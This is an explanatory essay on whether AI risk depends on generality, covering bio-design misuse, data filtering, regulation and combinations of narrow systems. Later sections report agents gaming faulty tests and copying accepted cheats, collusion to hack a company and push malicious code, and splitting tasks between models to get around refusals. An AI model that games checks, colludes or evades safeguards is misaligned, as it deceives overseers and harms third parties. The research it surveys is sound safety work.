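Models that design molecules or proteins could be dangerous without being general. A model that helps chemists avoid toxic drugs has to predict which molecules are toxic, and a person with bad intentions could use the same predictions to look for toxic substances. In 2022, Fabio Urbina and colleagues at a drug-discovery company warned that in less than six hours their own model had proposed about 40,000 molecules that it rated as highly toxic. The model couldn't hold a conversation or make a plan, and it had no goal of escaping human control.

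Someone who has a design must still make the substance, check that it works and find a way to use it, so narrow design models are likely to be most useful to people who already have skills and equipment. A general model could help beginners by explaining procedures, answering questions and suggesting what went wrong. Generality might therefore increase misuse mainly by increasing the number of people able to do harm, while a powerful narrow model might increase the harm that a few experts could do.

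*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much general models help beginners. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together stood in for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly gave 77 people access to the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had the internet but no AI. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the other group.

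The AI group did better in some other ways. About 69% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data fit a modest benefit best, but are also consistent with no benefit or a doubling.

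The trial was too small to narrow this down. The team had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but far fewer people finished. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. It is still good evidence that mid-2025 models could not turn most beginners into competent virologists in eight weeks. The models were general enough to discuss every step, but they often gave wrong DNA sequences, and beginners may not know enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone.

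The trial is much weaker evidence about later models. Participants had access to GPT-5 for only about the last two weeks, and the leading models have improved enormously since. Better models would presumably make fewer mistakes with DNA sequences, though a beginner would still have to learn to handle cells. The trial also included no experts, who might gain less from AI because they need less help, or more because they can ask better questions and recognise bad answers. The researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory, so the trial didn't test whether AI could help someone set one up. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate.

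### Blue cars and red cars

If developers could take the dangerous abilities out of a general model and leave the rest, danger wouldn't have to grow with generality. Yudkowsky compares asking for an AI that knows how to do good things but not bad things to asking for one that can drive blue cars but not red ones. The two driving skills are almost the same, so a developer would have to add a safeguard to stop the AI from driving red cars. If the safeguard failed, the AI could drive them immediately.

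Yudkowsky doesn't think all abilities are this close. Playing noughts and crosses doesn't require a general AI, and neither did playing Go, contrary to some serious predictions. People disagree about the cases in between, such as whether an AI could be a superb engineer but understand little about human psychology. Those who think most problems require the same underlying mental work tend to expect that an AI with one of these abilities could soon acquire the other.

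Since 2025, researchers have tested how closely some abilities are linked by removing subjects from a model's training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, some on ordinary text and others on text without documents related to biological threats. Their stricter filter searched for suspicious keywords and removed 8–9% of the documents. They tested the models on questions about biology that is relevant to weapons but not itself dangerous. They had to clean up the test first, because always picking the longest of the four answers would have scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing.

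The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version of the test, in which they couldn't compare the possible answers. They did about as well as the ordinary model on unrelated subjects and common sense. They still performed poorly on the filtered subject after the team had trained them on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of the kind of text the filter had removed. Methods that try to suppress knowledge after a model has learned it failed after much less of this training.

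But the filtered models could answer questions about biological threats when the team gave them a passage that contained the answer. Filtering had removed facts but left the ability to read a biology paper and use it. In Yudkowsky's analogy, the models had never seen a red car but could drive one if given the keys. This is a problem with agents that can search the web, because they can find such passages themselves. O'Brien and colleagues reply that if a search can find the information, a person could have found it without the model. That is true of facts that are easy to find and understand, but less true when the model has to combine a hundred papers.

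In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried a finer separation, removing medicine while keeping biology. They filtered individual words and phrases from the training data rather than whole documents. On medical text, their largest filtered model did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. It scored close to chance on two medical exams and slightly worse than an unfiltered model on biology, but showed no measurable loss in other subjects. The gap on medical text was wider for larger models.

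Some subjects overlap far more than this. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, trained small models on children's stories and left out certain topics. A model that had seen no stories about deadlines could still predict such stories as well as an ordinary model 65% of the way through its training. The contrast with medicine is partly due to size, since the largest medical model had about 70 times as many parameters. But a story about a deadline is also mostly like any other story, whereas medicine has many facts of its own.

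Roland and colleagues gave a model separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and an uncommon programming language, mainly so that one model could serve people with different permissions. Switching off a module had nearly the same effect as never training the model on that subject. Each module can be on or off, so one training run gives 2⁴ = 16 versions of the model, and a hospital could use one that includes virology but not nuclear physics.

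Across models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, removal worked better as the models grew. The researchers suspect this is because small models mostly learn how language works in general, which helps with every subject, while larger models learn more that is specific to each one. So a more capable model could be easier to divide by subject, which is surprising if one expects generality to make subjects harder to separate. But GPT-4 probably has several hundred times as many parameters as the largest model in this study, and nobody has shown that the trend continues that far.

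How well two subjects separate also depends on how a developer trains the model. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained six models on the same Wikipedia articles. They directed what each model learned about biology into a small set of parameters, but for a different share of its training. This technique comes from *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), which found that it removed biology with less damage to other knowledge than filtering the training data did. Wybitul and colleagues then made all six models forget biology, using three standard methods. Under two of them, for the same amount of forgetting, the models that kept biology most separate lost about a quarter as much other knowledge as the model that kept it least separate. Under the third, the benefit was small and uncertain.

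These experiments suggest that developers can separate whole fields of knowledge fairly well, at least in small models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) concludes that filtering works for entire fields of science but not for niche topics or simple tendencies such as being rude. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also finds filtering more effective for broad domains than for narrow behaviours. It is an open question whether filtering could separate attack from defence in cybersecurity. That case looks much closer to the blue and red cars, because a programmer fixing a flaw and a criminal exploiting it both have to find it first.

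When useful and dangerous knowledge are this closely related, it may be better to leave both in the model. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) proposes putting a special marker in front of hazardous sentences during training, then teaching the model to refuse questions about them. It reports that models refuse more precisely when they retain more of the hazardous subject, since they can distinguish a dangerous question from a harmless one that uses the same words. But anyone who gets past the refusals can still get the knowledge, which is especially worrying for models that people can download and retrain.

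None of these experiments removed the abilities behind the phone call in Yudkowsky's example. An AI that can plan, understand people and work around obstacles is useful for running a project, and it would need the same abilities to resist its operators. No particular set of documents teaches planning, so there is nothing obvious to filter out. Removing knowledge is a promising defence against some kinds of misuse, especially in biology, but not against loss of control.

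### What the rules cover

The European Union's AI Act is the clearest example of a law based on generality. It has special rules for "general-purpose" models, which must display "significant generality" and competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission has not defined "significant generality", but the Commission's *General FAQ* gives a rule of thumb that a model usually qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video.

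There can be exceptions in both directions. A model that can only transcribe speech doesn't qualify as general-purpose, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, and one that only forecasts the weather probably doesn't either. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if it took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, and its developer then has to do additional safety assessments. The Commission can also put a model trained with less compute in this category.

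Computing power is a poor guide to the danger from narrow models, though it is easy to count. By Aguirre's figures, AlphaFold took about 1/100,000 as much computing power to train as GPT-4, or roughly 2 × 10²⁰ operations. That is 1/500 of the lower European threshold. A dangerous design model of the same size would fall outside the rules for general-purpose models because it would be both too small and too narrow. Laws against making weapons would still apply to anyone who misused it, but its developer would not have to assess the risk under these rules.

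American state laws also take the size of the company into account. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models that are designed for generality and took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Its strictest duties, including publishing a safety framework, apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers both kinds of danger, expert help with weapons and models that evade their developers' control. New York's RAISE Act uses the same revenue threshold and takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar law in Illinois takes effect at the same time. It will also require annual independent audits from 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). A small company with a powerful biology model would fall outside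 the main duties of the California and New York laws.

AI companies' policies depend more on what a model can do than on how general it is. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has separate thresholds for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. That year, as a precaution, OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as having reached the "high" level for biology and chemistry. Anthropic added protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training make weapons.

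A single threshold for generality would hide the fact that a company's models can reach some risk thresholds and not others. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) treats that model as having reached the threshold for help with known types of chemical or biological weapon. According to Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic judged in November that the more recent Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold, for new types of weapon. But in an amended securities filing on November 10, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI that accelerates AI research, based on the progress it expected rather than what it had observed.

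These policies have a weakness, because each company chooses its own thresholds and largely decides for itself whether a model has crossed them. The policies can also miss a dangerous ability that nobody thought to list, which is the best argument for also having some rules that depend on generality. A law could require developers of very general models to look for unexpected dangers, and require developers of any model, however narrow, to test for a few known ones. Regulators would also need to assess models in combination, since some systems may be dangerous only together.

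## Danger from combining narrow systems

Narrow systems can be more dangerous together than apart, because one may supply a capability that another lacks. There are three main ways to combine them. One system can call others as tools, as when a chatbot runs a search engine and then a protein-design model. A person can run a chain, passing the output of each system to the next. Many agents can also trade work in a market or network that nobody fully directs. The main risk from chains is misuse, since the person running one can stop it. A network could also lead to loss of control, because it may have no operator who could switch it off.

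### Two specialists and a four-step plan

Suppose a plan has four steps that must all succeed. Specialist A is good at the first two and bad at the last two, and Specialist B is the reverse. A generalist is mediocre at all four. If the steps are independent, their chances of success multiply, as in the earlier example of a 50-step task.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Whole plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
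| A alone | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8% |
| B alone | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8% |
| Generalist | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 13% |
| A, then B | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 66% |

Someone who tested each specialist alone on the whole plan would see each fail more than 99% of the time and might conclude that both were harmless. The hand-off between them could also fail, perhaps because B can't use A's results in the form A produces. But if the hand-off works 80% of the time, the pair still succeeds 52% of the time. To match that, the generalist would need about an 85% chance of success on every step.

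Connecting two narrow systems changes neither of them, so the effects of the combination can cross a threshold even though neither system has crossed one in ability.

The example favors combinations because it needs only one hand-off. If A were good at steps 1 and 3 instead, there would be three hand-offs, and the pair's chance of success would fall to 34%. Some tasks are also hard to divide. In a negotiation, for example, each move depends on everything that came before, so a specialist who joins halfway through needs to know nearly all of it.

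### Who divides the task and judges the parts

The 66% figure also depends on somebody knowing which specialist to use. If a coordinator picked one at random for each step, the average chance of success per step would be 0.5, and the plan would succeed only 6% of the time, less often than with the generalist. A common objection is therefore that whoever divides the task, assigns the parts and judges the results has to understand the whole problem, so a combination is only as general as its coordinator. On this view, if the coordinator is a general AI, the danger comes from generality after all.

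The coordinator may need less understanding than this suggests, because the ability to judge results can partly replace knowing whom to ask. If it can reliably tell whether a step has worked, it can let both specialists try every step and keep whichever result is good, without knowing who is good at what. Each step then succeeds 91% of the time and the whole plan 69%, ignoring hand-offs. A simple program can do this when there is a clear test, such as whether some software runs. Trying both doesn't help when a failed attempt gives the plan away, or when nobody can judge a result for months.

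In cases of misuse, a person can be the coordinator. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, paired strong models that refuse harmful requests with weaker ones that often comply but lack skill. In one test of 300 software security problems, a pair succeeded 43% of the time, while neither model managed more than about 3% alone. Dividing the task was not enough, since the weaker model still did no better than about 3% when it handled all the parts. The strong model never produced anything harmful, and nobody had to bypass its safeguards.

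In some of these tests, a person decided in advance how to divide the task. In others, the weaker model coordinated the work, which is fairly good evidence against the objection. The exact figures are less certain, since one AI model wrote the problems and another marked the answers, but marking errors are unlikely to explain a rise from 3% to 43%. The results also suggest that the problem will grow, because success tended to rise when either model was better.

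Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a criminal hacking group that has since done something similar, splitting a campaign among several AI agents to get around safeguards.

### Drexler's AI services

A fixed procedure might coordinate far more systems than a person could. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) proposed that general intelligence could take the form of "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each do a limited job, such as translating text or designing a part. One of the services would be developing new services. Drexler considers "comprehensive" here equivalent to the "general" in AGI. His proposal resembles the Swiss army knife view of the mind, except that the collection can add new services.

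His model is the modern company. A firm that builds and runs a chemical plant needs chemists, engineers and accountants, and nobody in it has mastered all three subjects. Managers have to know who should do what and when, and this knowledge overlaps only a little with what the specialists know.

Drexler also suggests how software could assign the work. It would represent each task and each service as a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions, with similar ones close together, and then find the services nearest to each task. One method for this kind of search, which the retailer Alibaba used to recommend products, could find 100 near neighbours among more than 10 million points in milliseconds. If no service was close enough, the system would pass the task to a service that builds new services.

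This is a plausible way to find a specialist for a step, but something still has to divide a large goal into steps. Drexler expects high-level services to do this by delegating to narrower ones. Richard Ngo replied in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) that combining limited modules to do new tasks well seems to require a broad understanding of the world. A system trained to combine modules might also use them to pursue its own goals.

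Defenders of the proposal answer that the overseer could consist of limited services. A planner might think for an hour, write a plan and stop. A second system would then carry out the plan one step at a time. Neither system has a long-term goal, but together they can pursue one. A critic pointed out that a planner asked to cure cancer could still propose deceiving anyone likely to object. The danger would then lie in the plan, which is an advantage because people can read a plan before anyone acts on it. They lose this protection if they stop reading plans to save time.

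Drexler expected such a collection to be safer than a single general agent. Developers could test each part separately, limit what it knows and have independent systems check its work. A component built to do one job efficiently would have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". But he also listed serious risks. Services could help bad actors or someone building a dangerous general agent, and connected services might start to behave like an agent that nobody intended to create.

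A collection of services could become dangerous well before it is comprehensive, because harmful services may arrive before the ones that protect people from them. Some harmful services need only technical skill in one field, while protecting people from them may take broad judgement about politics and human behaviour.

Drexler's forecast has a mixed record. He thought the practical reasons to build general agents were surprisingly weak. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues the opposite, that systems which act on their own will be more intelligent, efficient and valuable than ones that only advise people. Developers have largely built agents, and the leading models of late 2026 are general ones. Drexler also thought it would be surprising if one design were best for playing Go, recognizing faces and translating, but the transformer has since proved very versatile. However, the leading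 models often call tools and hand parts of a job to other agents, which is closer to what he described.

### A network that becomes general

A market could coordinate systems without a central planner. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, argue that general ability may first appear in a network of limited agents rather than in one system. They call this "patchwork AGI". One reason they give is that the best model is too expensive for most jobs, so companies will use many cheaper specialists and connect them through shared communication standards.

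They give the example of agents writing a financial report. One agent finds news and company filings, a second extracts the figures, and a third writes code to analyse trends. A fourth coordinates the work and combines the results. The group can write the report even if no single agent could. In a large enough market, the agents might not need the coordinator, because they could find each other and buy the skills they lacked.

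Some of the narrow parts could be people. A network might set its own objectives and pay humans for physical work or specialist advice, without any of them knowing the purpose of the whole project. Tomašev and colleagues would still count this as patchwork AGI in a weaker sense. This arrangement reverses the usual case of misuse, in which a person has the plan and the AI supplies the abilities they lack.

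They allow that a network could become general either gradually, as it gains skills, or suddenly, when someone introduces a better way of assigning work. The sudden change could be large. With the two specialists, moving from random to correct assignment raises the chance of success from 6% to 66%, even though tests of the individual agents before and after would show no change.

Recognising the change would therefore require monitoring the network. Tomašev and colleagues suggest tracking the hardest tasks the best groups of agents can do, and looking for clusters of agents that persistently work closely together. They admit that the change may not happen at a clear moment, in which case the growth of a group's abilities would be more informative than any fixed threshold.

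Single models have become much more capable since the paper came out, when most could not finish software tasks that take people three hours. One agent with a search engine and a way to run code can now do all four jobs in the financial example. This makes it less likely that general ability will appear first in a network of weak, narrow systems, but it doesn't make networks any safer, since general agents can combine too.

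Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of protection:

- market rules, such as limits on access to the outside world and automatic halts when activity surges
- minimum safety standards for each agent
- monitoring of the whole network
- outside regulation, including legal liability and insurance

They point out that layers like these work well only if their failures are largely unrelated. Suppose each layer misses one dangerous event in ten. If the misses are independent, all four layers will miss only one event in 10,000. But they will all miss one in ten if they have the same blind spot. Shared blind spots seem likely if copies of one model do both the work and the monitoring.

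Nobody has built the full system, and some designs leave out the hardest part, which is detecting when a group of agents is consolidating into something more general. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) describes an architecture that monitors individual agents and unusual dealings between pairs of them. The paper acknowledges that this would miss consolidation in larger groups, and that aligning every agent does not guarantee an aligned group.

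### Cheating that spreads between agents

Joining a group can change how an agent behaves as well as what it can achieve. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. These agents were language models rather than narrow systems, but the results matter for any group whose members can see each other's work.

Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution would fail. The instructions forbade tricks to get past the tests and told agents to report any problem they could not solve as written. An agent cheated if it made its code pass anyway, for example by having the code output the wrong answer that the test required. In most experiments, agents could also open a record of their teammates' submissions.

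| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| An accepted cheat | 94% |

These figures come from separate experiments with one OpenAI model, so small differences between rows mean little. The reviewer caught 171 of 172 cheats, yet about a third of the agents that then saw those cheats also cheated. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat gives other agents both permission to cheat and a method. The method alone could explain why some agents copied work they could see had failed.

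A low rate of cheating per agent can therefore be misleading. If each of 16 agents independently had a 7% chance of cheating, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.93¹⁶, or 69%. If the automatic check accepted that cheat and put it in the record, most of the other agents would probably cheat too.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours and none of the work was labelled. One planted agent cheated in every round. When honest agents stayed silent, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When honest agents posted warnings, 12% of the other agents cheated after the same number of rounds. In smaller teams, the timing of warnings mattered. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled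 cheat, but 82% copied one already marked as accepted in the record.

These results may not generalise far, because about 80% of the agents ran on the same model and all the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test. Other OpenAI models also copied accepted cheats, but Claude Opus 5.5 never did, and reported the faulty test all 84 times. An earlier Claude model did worse than GPT-5.5 in a different study that Vaid cites, so this may not hold for every Claude model or every setting. The habit also didn't always last. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat often cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation (70%, against 32% of those that had not), but when the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

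Cheating can also start and spread without a planted cheater. The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes an experiment in which Google DeepMind set 100 agents to work on 71 open problems. One agent found a flaw in the scoring system, and the trick for exploiting it spread through a shared library of successful work and then through messages. Some agents were reluctant at first but gave in to competitive pressure. Others objected, but nobody was actively monitoring the agents' complaint channel.

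More serious cases have happened outside experiments. According to Anderson, a swarm of OpenAI agents secretly coordinated to hack another company. In another incident, Anthropic agents coordinated while pressing a volunteer maintainer of public software to accept malicious code. Anthropic expects that agents could soon interact with each other more than people interact with people or with agents, before anyone understands how to make this go well.

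### Testing more than one system at a time

Testing a system alone doesn't establish an upper limit on what it can do with other systems. Developers can't test every combination, because thirty systems can form 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three, and each new release adds hundreds more.

Detailed profiles would help evaluators choose which combinations to test. Nobody could guess from a 0.8% success rate on the whole plan that the two specialists would be dangerous together. But if evaluators had measured each step separately, they could have predicted the 66% without running the pair. They could do the same for a new model by finding its weakest steps and looking for an existing system that is good at them. Jones and colleagues add that developers should keep doing this for as long as a model is in use, because a system that fills the gap may come out a year later.

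Vaid recommends letting agents see other agents' graded work during safety tests to reveal changes in behaviour, which profiles of ability won't show. Better tests of single agents would also reveal some of the problem. When Vaid told agents working alone that the system accepts any code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, although they had seen no cheat to copy. So a test should include the instructions an agent will get in real use. Vaid also suggests that systems accept work only after it passes hidden tests, which would keep many cheats from gaining approval.

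Rules that classify systems one by one have the same gap. A combination of systems could have all three properties that worry Aguirre even if no part has more than one. For example, a protein-design model could supply the expert skill, a chatbot could supply the generality, and a simple program that repeatedly calls both could supply the autonomy. The European thresholds for computing power also apply to each model separately, so a group of small models could stay below them.

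Regulators could instead put duties on whoever deploys the combination. Tomašev and colleagues compare this to corporate law, which holds a firm liable as a single entity even when no employee is responsible for the whole outcome. They also propose tying every agent's identity to a legal owner. That should work reasonably well when all the agents belong to one company. In an open market, a harmful project could involve agents from hundreds of owners, none of whom knew more than a small part of the plan.
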